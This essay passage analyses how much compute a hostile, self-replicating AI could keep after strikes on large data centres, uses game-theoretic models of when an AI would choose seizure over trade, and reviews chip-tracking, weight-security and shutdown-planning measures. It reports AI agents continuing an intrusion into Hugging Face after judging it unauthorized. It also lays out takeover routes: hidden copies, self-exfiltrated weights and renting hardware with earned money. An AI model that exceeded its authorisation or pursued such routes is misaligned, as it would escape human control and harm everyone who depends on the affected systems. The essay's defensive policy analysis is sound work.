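The July incident is also a reason to be cautious about relying on an AI's respect for human wishes. One of the agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued. Recognising a limit did not stop the agents from crossing it, though this does not refute Thorstad, because nobody had asked the agent to shut down.

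People could also start the spread on purpose. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate danger because criminals or governments could release a self-replicating agent with instructions to keep going. The agent would not need its own desire to survive, and the people who released it might be unable to call it back.

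## Adding up the estimate and what it means for the choice between seizure and trade

The formula for surviving capacity gives very different results for different AIs. The estimates below cover a closed frontier model with 5 trillion parameters, whose weights exist only at sites run by its developer and cloud partners, and two open-weight models, one with a trillion parameters and one with 30 billion. In each case, an attacker destroys everything at the 99 large sites on Epoch AI's list. The results are rough calculations, not published estimates, and some inputs are guesses.

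### The inputs

The world has between 35 and 50 million H100-equivalents. Judging by power figures, about a third of them are at the large sites, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44% for the 86 sites it covered in September 2026. The strike would leave about 20 million if the stock is 35 million and the share is 44%, and about 33 million if the stock is 50 million and the share is a third.

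For the closed model, the estimate starts with the hardware its developer uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic used 1.2 million, by Epoch AI's middle estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that both companies' computing power will grow about fourfold in 2026, so a leading developer should now have 5 to 7 million. Much of this is probably at large sites, since one campus in Indiana held about 500,000 of Anthropic's 1.2 million. The estimate therefore assumes that only 25% to 50% of the developer's hardware survives.

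| Input | Closed, 5 trillion | Open, 1 trillion | Open, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators left after the strike | 1.25–3.5 million | 20–33 million | 20–33 million |
| Gaming cards able to run it (assumed) | None | None | 2–10 million |
| Share technically usable (assumed) | All | 50–90% | All |
| Share the AI can obtain (assumed) | 1–50% | 0.01–1% | 0.01–1% |
| Accelerators per copy | 63 | 13 | 1 |

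The obtainable shares are the weakest inputs. For the closed model, 1% means the owners have regained control of nearly every surviving site, and 50% means they have lost half of them. For the open models, 1% is a generous upper limit. It would give the trillion-parameter model about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost nearly $8 billion a year to rent at $3 an hour each. The AI could probably get that many only through break-ins on a huge scale or with help from a large cloud company.

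The number of gaming cards with enough memory is also a guess. Each card counts as a third of an H100 but can run one copy of the small model.

In the low case for the 30-day figures, owners remove the AI from half of its machines every 10 days and it finds no new ones, so it keeps an eighth of them. In the high case, its hardware doubles every 17 days, the rate at which the Emotet botnet may have recovered, and reaches 3.4 times its starting amount. The closed model's hardware is capped at 3.5 million H100-equivalents, the most its developer could have left. That cap would not apply if a copy reached other companies' hardware.

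| System | H100-equivalents just after the strike | H100-equivalents after 30 days | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, 5 trillion | 12,500 to 1.75 million | 1,600 to 3.5 million | 25 to 56,000 |
| Open, 1 trillion | 1,000 to 300,000 | 125 to 1 million | 9 to 77,000 |
| Open, 30 billion | 2,100 to 360,000 | 260 to 1.2 million | 280 to 1.5 million |

The closed model has the most hardware because it starts inside one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, although the smallest model could run far more copies. The closed model is also the only one of the three that humans could plausibly shut down completely. If its owners control every surviving site, they can switch them all off, and nobody else has the weights to restart the model.

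### Which inputs matter most

The estimate depends most on the share the AI can obtain. Raising that share from its low to its high value multiplies the result by 50 for the closed model and by 100 for the open ones. No other input in the first table changes any result by more than a factor of three. After 30 days, growth and removal also matter, because an open model then has 27 times as much hardware, relative to what it started with, in the high case as in the low case.

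Better evidence about how many owners would notice an intruder, or knowingly rent to one, would therefore improve these estimates a great deal, while better satellite images of data centres would help very little.

Destroying all 99 sites removes only 33% to 44% of the hardware the trillion-parameter model might use. Without destroying any hardware, reducing the share the model can obtain from 1% to 0.1% removes 90%.

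Gaming cards supply only 3% to 9% of the small model's total, so even a large error in their number would hardly change it. The cards would matter more if home computers were much easier to take over than servers. For example, if the AI obtained 1% of the cards but only 0.01% of the accelerators, the cards would supply most of its computing power. They would also matter more if demand moved from data centres to smaller models on people's own devices, which *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) describes as possible.

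### What the strike would achieve

Shutting down every running copy is realistic only for the closed model, and only if its owners control all the surviving sites. Even in the low case, nine copies of the trillion-parameter model are still running after a month, and anyone who has downloaded the weights could start more.

All three models can be held to 1,000 copies, the invented danger level used earlier, in the low case, but none can in the high case. Even in the low case, the small model starts with about 2,200 copies and takes about 12 days to fall below 1,000. That limit is probably too strict for the small model, because each copy can do much less than a copy of a frontier model.

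Whether the strike stops further training also depends on the case. All the high estimates exceed the 100,000 H100-equivalents that a frontier run might take, and all the low ones are far below it. The closed model is the most likely of the three to be able to train a successor, because its hardware would be in working data centres with fast links. Training one would be much harder for an open model with 300,000 H100-equivalents spread over thousands of owners. Frontier runs are also growing, and Epoch AI has projected that the largest could soon use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which only the closed model's highest estimate reaches.

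The strike delays the AI, but not by much. If the AI's hardware doubles every 17 days, destroying 33% to 44% of it sets the trillion-parameter model back 10 to 14 days. The closed model loses 50% to 75% of its hardware, which sets it back 17 to 34 days. A two-week delay could be worthwhile if investigators used it to remove the AI from other machines, but it is a small benefit for bombing 99 sites, most of them in the United States.

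### Common errors

Four errors can spoil an estimate like this, and each leaves a recognisable sign.

- Counting shares instead of amounts. The sign is a percentage with no total beside it. The share of the world's AI compute at sites tracked by Epoch AI rose from 26% in March 2026 to 44% in September, partly because analysts added sites. That looks like good news for denial, but the amount at all other sites grew from about 15 million H100-equivalents to about 18 million.
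- Adding up chips that the AI can't use. An estimate with this error gives the same answer whatever the size of the model. Phones and home computers might add 35 million H100-equivalents on paper, nearly doubling the world total, but they add almost nothing for a model with 5 trillion parameters.
- Treating surviving weights as surviving ability. Here the estimate counts files and never asks what they will run on. A thief with the closed model's weights and 62 H100s can't hold even one complete copy in the chips' memory at 8 bits per weight.
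- Ignoring regrowth. The estimate gives a figure but no date. In the 30 days after the strike, buyers would normally receive another 2.4 million H100-equivalents, which the table above leaves out.

The first and last errors usually make denial look more effective than it is, and the other two make it look less effective. An estimate with several of these errors can be about right by luck, but it will be wrong as soon as the hardware or the model changes.

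### When seizure pays

An AI that cares only about what it gains should seize human resources when:

chance of success × value of what it can hold − cost of fighting > what trade offers

An AI with more surviving hardware has a better chance of winning. It can also hold more afterwards, because it needs running copies to guard and use what it has taken.

The left side follows the bargaining model of war that Goldstein uses. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses such a model to work out which deals both sides would accept. If two sides can divide $100 or fight for all of it, with even chances of winning and a cost of $20 each, each side expects to get $30 from fighting. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if side A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of the prize, both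 prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

Fearon's model is about states and keeps the prize fixed. This section extends the model by letting the prize depend on the AI's hardware. The numbers in the next table are invented. They assume that total resources are worth 100, that the AI would lose 10 by fighting, and that it would get 20 through trade.

| The AI's hardware | Chance of success | Value it can hold | Value of seizure | Better choice |
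|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 25% | 60 | 5 | Trade |
| Partly dispersed | 40% | 70 | 18 | Trade, narrowly |
| Widely dispersed | 55% | 80 | 34 | Seizure |

Dispersal changes the AI's choice here even though the AI is no more intelligent and trade offers as much as before. If humans offered nothing, the AI would choose seizure in all three rows, so denial works only alongside a worthwhile offer.

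War is still avoidable in the last row. Suppose that resources worth 80 survive whoever wins and that humans also lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 34 to the AI and 26 to humans, so both would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 34 and 74 to war. When its hardware was concentrated, the AI would have accepted anything above 5. Dispersal therefore increases how much humans must concede to avoid war before it makes a peaceful deal impossible.

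### Why the two sides might still fight

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational sides fail to find a deal that both prefer to war. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and can gain by lying about them. In the $100 example, if each side is certain that it would win, each demands at least $80, so no split can satisfy both.

An AI with hidden copies of itself could prove they existed only by revealing where they were, which would let humans destroy them. Since an AI with no copies could also claim to have thousands, humans would have reason to doubt any such claim and might strike an AI that was telling the truth.

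The other reason is that one side may later have an incentive to break the deal. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail in this way. In the high case above, the AI's hardware more than triples in the month after a strike. If humans stopped attacking in return for a promise, they would soon face a much stronger opponent with less reason to keep its promise. They would do better to continue the strikes, and because the AI would expect this, it would have little reason to offer a truce.

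### What denial adds to trade

Salib and Goldstein use a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. If both hold back, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack.

The original game doesn't cover the case where humans can destroy the AI's hardware, but it is easy to adapt. Suppose this ability halves what the AI gains from attacking humans who hold back, from 5,000 points to 2,500. The AI would now rather hold back if it expected humans to do the same. But the ability to destroy hardware doesn't bring peace on its own, because humans still gain 5,000 from attacking an AI that holds back. The AI should therefore expect an attack and should attack too.

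Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts. Each round of trade earns each side 3 points, and trade can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned more from trade than the 5,000 points it would get from a successful attack. With denial, an attack is worth only 2,500 points to the AI, so trade is worth more after 834 rounds.

Denial matters more if the AI is impatient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and expect that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 points, which is more than an attack worth 2,500 but less than one worth 5,000. For such an AI, the threat to its hardware determines whether it trades at all. Humans need to be patient too, because denying the AI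 its hardware doesn't reduce what they could gain by attacking it.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest that humans could build a "dead hand", a system that would respond to an AI takeover by destroying resources the AI wants. In the inequality, this reduces the value of what the AI can hold. The threat doesn't depend on humans being willing to carry it out after a defeat. But if the AI wants computing power, dispersal weakens this threat too, because the system can destroy only the hardware it can reach.

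### What scattered hardware is worth

Destroying much of an AI's hardware might deprive it of most of what it wants, even if thousands of copies survived. An AI reduced to scattered hardware would think more slowly, its copies would find it harder to work together, and it would lose much of the industry that supplies it. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans can maintain server farms while AIs do more valuable work, and that war would end this arrangement by killing the workers.

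The inequality shows when this objection holds. With a 55% chance of success, the widely dispersed AI prefers seizure only if it can hold more than about 55 of the 100. If scattered hardware lets it hold only 40, seizure is worth 12, so trade is better.

The objection is convincing for the open models in the low case. A few dozen copies of the trillion-parameter model could commit serious crimes, but they could hardly run a country's factories and power stations. The objection is much weaker for the closed model in the high case, which would have 1.75 million H100-equivalents in working data centres, about as much computing power as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

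Even a badly damaged AI might expect to recover. If it is as patient as Thompson suggests, it will compare trade with what it could control after years of rebuilding. Denial then has to keep the AI weak or give humans time to remove it, and a single strike may not do either. An AI that wants to prevent something, such as its own shutdown or a rival's success, might also need very little industry to do so.

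### How denial could divide a coalition

Several AIs might attack together, and a strike on the large sites would hurt some of them much more than others. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player and think this is plausible for copies that share goals and can coordinate. It is less plausible for different models with different goals.

Suppose a large closed model and a small open one plan a joint attack that has a 50% chance of success. Each gives up 5 to take part. The numbers are again invented.

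| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| What it could hold if the large sites survive | 50 | 20 |
| What it could hold if humans destroy them | 15 | 20 |
| Value of attacking if the sites survive | 20 | 5 |
| Value of attacking if humans destroy them | 2.5 | 5 |
| What trade offers | 15 | 4 |

Without a strike, both models prefer to attack. If they expect humans to destroy the large sites, the large model prefers to trade, while the small one still prefers to attack. The small model gains only 1 more from attacking than from trading, so it can't offer the large model the 12.5 it would need to stay in the attack. If the large model leaves and the small one's chance of success falls to 10%, attacking alone is worth −3 to the small model, so it trades as well.

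This result is hopeful because the most capable members of a coalition would probably depend most on large sites. A threat to those sites might have little effect on a small model but could still deprive it of the partner it needs to win.

The small model could offer the large one something other than a share of the gains, such as help hiding the large model's weights on scattered hardware. But the large model would have to trust the small one to restore it after the war, when the small one would need it less. If the two models shared the same goals, trust would not be a problem, and the threat would probably fail to divide them. The large model might accept heavy losses as long as the small one could carry on.

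Humans would also have to spare the members that chose trade. The large model is the easiest to hit, so it might expect humans to destroy its sites whatever it did. Trade would then offer it nothing, and it would do better to attack, which has an expected value of 2.5. Sparing it may be difficult because cloud companies run models from several developers at the same sites, so a strike on a hostile model could also destroy one that had kept its agreement.

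## Choosing measures that keep denial possible

A shutdown or strike has to deal with the hardware and weights as they are when a crisis comes, but governments and companies can improve that starting point in advance. They can limit how many chips exist, make chips easier to find, keep the weights in fewer hands, or make it harder for an AI to obtain machines. Each measure affects part of the formula for surviving capacity.

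Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cover most of the options. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues listed 35 interventions and rated how ready the technology for each one was, from "high" (no technical obstacles) to "low" (no working prototype). They also matched the interventions to the powers to restrict training, inference and post-training. Barnett's August 2026 paper identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and assesses how reversible each one is.

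| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, including models that improve by running longer; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people |

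Most of the reversible losses are political, since a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. Everything in the last row is knowledge or software, which no one can take back once others have copied it. If these judgements are right, protecting weights is more urgent than tracking chips.

Barnett also argues that no clear warning comes before a point of no return. Nobody knows how far hardware can spread before restraint fails, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, but this argument supports early action at any date, however low the danger. Barnett replies that the recommended steps impose little burden today and don't halt AI development. That reply is convincing for a register of chips, but less so for withholding weights, which imposes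 a real burden from the start.

### Limiting how many chips exist

The most direct way to reduce the number of AI chips is to stop making them. Barnett and colleagues describe a global pause on producing new ones. The most advanced chips come from only a few dozen factories, which are large, expensive and fragile. Rival governments could check whether a factory had closed by looking at satellite images and its electricity use.

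No pause is in force. A pause would leave existing chips in place, but the share of them that humans must stop to meet a given goal would no longer rise.

A milder measure is to keep chip factories from spreading to more countries. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that allied countries would have 150 days to align their export controls with US rules. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing with a requirement for US permission.

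Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. The risk with export controls is that a country cut off from foreign machines has more reason to develop its own, which would eventually make production harder to track. Barnett notes that new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature, so this risk is probably distant.

### Recording and checking where chips are

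A register of chips reduces the share that stays running in a shutdown, because owners and governments can switch off only the machines they know about. If the hyperscalers and every owner in the United States switched off their chips, about 5.5 million H100-equivalents would still be running. If a register let other governments find and switch off 80% of those, about 1.1 million would remain.

Chipmakers and their distributors could start such a register from their sales records, and Barnett and colleagues rated shipment tracking as highly ready. But chips can move after they are sold, and sales records don't show their current location, which is why there is interest in chips that can report it themselves.

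One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a coded question to a chip and receives the answer 4 milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 800 km there and back. The chip is therefore at most 400 km away and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delays.

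The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to let Congress add it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Faisal reports that congressional leaders needed no further approvals to attach them.

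It was not yet law as of 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a similar chip measure from the bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI security advocacy group estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

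Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may do little for denial at first. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) finds several weaknesses in the version the House committee approved, though Rehman has no legal training and the final text may differ.

- The Commerce Department would have a year to require the first security mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. At current rates, buyers outside the United States would receive about 8 million H100-equivalents in that time.
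- Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes.
- The department could choose periodic audits instead of location signals, and the bill doesn't require the audits to be unannounced.
- It could keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but wouldn't have to. This optional record is the closest thing in the bill to a register.

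Surprise matters more than thoroughness in an audit. If 20 of a site's 1,000 servers are missing, an inspector who checks 100 of the 1,000 at random has an 88% chance of noticing, but an owner who knows the date in advance has time to prepare.

The act also covers only chips that are exported or change hands abroad. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where the government can order owners to switch off their chips but has no equivalent record of who the owners are. The act may work well against smuggling, but it leaves out most of the hardware that denial would need to cover.

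The industry disputes whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has said Nvidia's staff privately told him they could carry out such checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

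Nvidia's actions now support Foster. On 30 November, the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates a chip's location from signal delays and other data. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is probably less than 1% of the world's stock, but it makes the "low" rating Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking in 2025 out of date for basic checks.

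Barnett wants a stronger measure, a tamper-resistant mechanism that owners can't turn off and that lets a chip work only while it can prove where it is. Such a chip would stop by itself if someone moved it to an unapproved place, even if nobody knew where it had gone. But anyone who took control of the approval system could disable legitimate chips, including those that defenders were using.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a broader version of this objection. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so reporting location would be a small change. This is a good answer for chips that only report, but it doesn't cover chips that stop working when a check fails.

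Whistleblowers could help too. In May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Barnett builds on a draft international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025. The agreement would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold and move every cluster of AI chips above a set size into monitored data centres. Inspectors from other countries would check that each government complied. Ordinary use of today's models could continue.

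The size limit determines which models a shutdown could not reach. The table shows what one unmonitored cluster could run, counting only the memory needed to store the weights at 4 bits each.

| Largest unmonitored cluster | What it could run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | Even a model with 5 trillion parameters, which needs 32 |
| 31 H100s | A model with a trillion parameters, which needs seven |
| 6 H100s | A model with 30 billion parameters, which needs one |

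A limit of 1,000 would prevent a training run the size of Marin's on one unmonitored cluster but would barely restrict inference. A limit of six would require monitoring of every ordinary eight-chip AI server, including those in universities and hospitals. Barnett expects restrictions at that scale to be so difficult that never training the dangerous model would be far easier.

Rules that count only computing power could also miss slower machines with enough memory to hold a large model. Two desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each can hold a trillion-parameter model, though they calculate far more slowly than a rack of accelerators. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible response to training across many sites. The same cap would help limit inference.

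Selling access instead of chips would have a similar effect without moving anyone's hardware. Barnett suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from cloud companies, which keep their chips in large, known buildings. So far the market is moving in the opposite direction, and compute outside the five hyperscalers' control has grown fivefold in two years. Cheap rental doesn't help the many buyers who want to keep their data private or avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

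Rental puts more chips where humans can switch them off, but it can also make things worse, because an AI with money or a stolen account can rent them too. Rental helps only if cloud companies know who their customers are.

### Keeping weights in few hands

Secure weights keep an AI on its developer's and cloud partners' machines, where humans have a chance of stopping every copy. Developers and their cloud partners have to do most of the work of securing them, though governments can set requirements. Barnett and colleagues rated weight security "medium" in 2025, meaning it still needed significant effort. No developer is known to have reached the highest level on RAND's scale. Even strong security against thieves may not stop the model from copying out its own weights.

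Keeping fewer copies makes it much easier to destroy them all, but it also makes a service easier to knock out. Amazon's customers in Bahrain found that their data was vulnerable for the same reason. Encrypting the spare copies reduces this conflict, because a developer can then make them all useless by destroying the key. Destroying the key doesn't affect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

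Researchers are also working on models that run only on particular hardware, which would reduce the share of surviving chips that is technically usable. Barnett and colleagues rated this idea "low" and gave the same rating to models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes.

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights or never publish them. This needs no new technology, and the leading American developers already keep their best models closed. It fails when another developer publishes a model that is nearly as good. In early December 2026 the best American open model was 84 days behind the best Chinese one, so if only Chinese developers had withheld their models, open models would have been set back by at most that long. A longer delay would require developers in every leading country to withhold theirs.

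Twelve weeks could still be useful if defenders used the new model during that time to find and fix flaws in common software. But a delay helps only defenders who can use the model, and the June 2026 suspension showed that access depends on governments as well as developers.

### Checking customers and rehearsing a shutdown

Customer checks can limit the share of hardware an AI obtains, which is the input that most affects the estimates. A cloud company verifies who is renting its accelerators and refuses or investigates customers it can't identify. Barnett and colleagues would extend such checks to online banks and freelance work sites, because an AI that pays for its hardware has to earn money.

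If such checks halved the AI's earnings in the earlier rental example, from $21 to $10.50 an hour for each H100, its hardware would double every 12 days instead of every five.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will apply the US Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide. The AI Overwatch Act would also address Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. These measures are aimed at customers linked to China, but checking who is behind an account could also help find a hostile AI.

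Identity checks don't stop the AI from taking machines by force, and someone with a genuine identity could rent machines on its behalf. Barnett and colleagues therefore also suggest searching for software flaws on a large scale before an emergency and running publicity campaigns that urge people not to cooperate with a rogue AI.

A shutdown plan settles in advance who can give the order, which machines stop first, how to reach their owners and which services must stay on. Without one, governments would have to settle all this while the AI grew. If its hardware doubles every five days, it would quadruple during ten days of argument. At the slower rate of one doubling every 17 days, it would grow by half.

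Most public examples of such plans are company procedures, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responding to alarms, although RAND has urged governments to plan together. A plan can fail because it covers too small an emergency. Yandex, for example, had rehearsed losing one data centre but lost three. A plan can also fail because nobody dares to use it, since the first planned shutdown may follow a false alarm and would still cause real losses.

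Barnett and colleagues recommend fail-safe mechanisms for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, mainly to contain damage that AI causes. The same preparation makes the threat of denial more believable because it makes a shutdown less painful. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without cloud services could still protect its patients during a shutdown.

### The case for dispersal and openness

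Many of these measures concentrate computing power and knowledge, and people have good reasons to want both spread out.

Whoever controls the data centres has power over everyone who rents them. Barnett and colleagues list extreme concentration of power among the main dangers of AI, including governments that use AI surveillance to entrench themselves. In June 2026 an order to one company cut off customers around the world for over two weeks. It would not have affected a firm running an open model on its own servers. Barnett also expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer, so a policy that sends more customers to the largest clouds could strengthen opposition to later policies.

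One reply is that many companies and universities could keep their own servers in the same monitored site, as businesses already do in ordinary data centres. Inspectors would need to know only what the chips are and broadly how their owners use them. This would protect owners against a dominant cloud company, but not against the government that controls the building's power supply.

Concentrating computing power in a few large sites also makes it a more attractive target. A rival state can bomb or seize them more easily than thousands of small ones, and a hostile AI that takes one over gains hardware that works well together. Giving each site separate management systems and power switches that no software can operate would reduce this danger, since an AI that captured one site would not automatically control the next. These measures can't remove the danger, because the strategy relies on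 having large sites to hit.

The same goes for civil services, which suffer when large sites fail, as they did in Bahrain and Russia in 2026. Monitoring rules could cover accelerators and leave the ordinary processors that run payrolls and medical records dispersed. This separation will become less useful as hospitals and banks start to depend on AI, a change that Barnett classes as difficult to reverse.

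Open weights help defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack after the leading closed models refused to help. Much of the evidence about self-replicating AI also comes from open models, because researchers at Palisade Research and elsewhere could run them in isolated networks and copy their weights. Without open models, fewer people outside the big companies could have checked whether the danger was real.

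Barnett and colleagues propose "structured access" as a substitute, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets chosen users work with the model under controls. This could meet many researchers' needs, and the developer could withdraw access later, which it can't do after publishing the weights. But Hugging Face needed a model that would answer immediately and that no supplier could withdraw. Structured access would have helped only if the developer had approved it beforehand. The case for openness is therefore strongest for models that defenders need and that could do limited harm if misused, and weakest for a model that could run a large replication campaign by itself.

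States outside the scheme would keep their chips. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 40 training runs using 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might deal with a few small holdouts, but large amounts of untracked hardware could make the scheme unworkable. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

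Denial requires less of these states than a ban on training does. A government that rejects foreign inspectors would still want a hostile AI off its own machines, and it could switch those machines off without showing anyone its records. The danger is greater if a government shelters the AI because it expects to benefit.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would give governments a great deal of new power over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive ones, if it were possible at all. Their argument is sound if such AI is likely to arrive. Otherwise, people would have accepted the oversight for nothing, and it could persist because governments rarely give up powers quickly.

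### What still helps once weights are public

Publication ends any realistic hope of destroying every copy of a model, but each copy still needs hardware.

| Measure | While the weights are closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security and fewer copies | Keep a complete shutdown possible | No help with that model; still protect better ones |
| Withheld release | Keeps the model on known hardware | Too late |
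| Limits on chip production | Slow the growth of the stock | Still help, slowly |
| Registers and location checks | Help find stray copies | Still help with data-centre chips |
| Monitored clusters | Mainly restrict training | Restrict inference only if the size limit is very low |
| Cloud access instead of small sales | Keeps chips in known places | Still helps if providers check customers |
| Customer checks | A second line of defence | Among the most useful measures left |
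| Shutdown plans | Could stop every copy | Reduce the number of copies and buy time |

Several partial measures can together greatly reduce the computing power a hostile AI can obtain, because the factors in the formula multiply. In the high case, an open trillion-parameter model had about 300,000 H100-equivalents just after a strike, enough for 23,000 copies. Suppose a register and a rehearsed shutdown leave 11 million H100-equivalents running worldwide instead of 33 million, and customer checks and better security cut the share the AI can obtain from 1% to 0.1%. It would then have about 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 760 copies, which is below the invented danger level of 1,000 used earlier.

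The same measures would do much less against the 30-billion-parameter model. It could start with 330,000 copies on accelerators and 100,000 on gaming cards. The measures would cut the copies on accelerators to 11,000 but leave all 100,000 on gaming cards, so about 90% of the remaining copies would be in people's homes. Reducing the total further would depend mainly on how well people secure their own computers.
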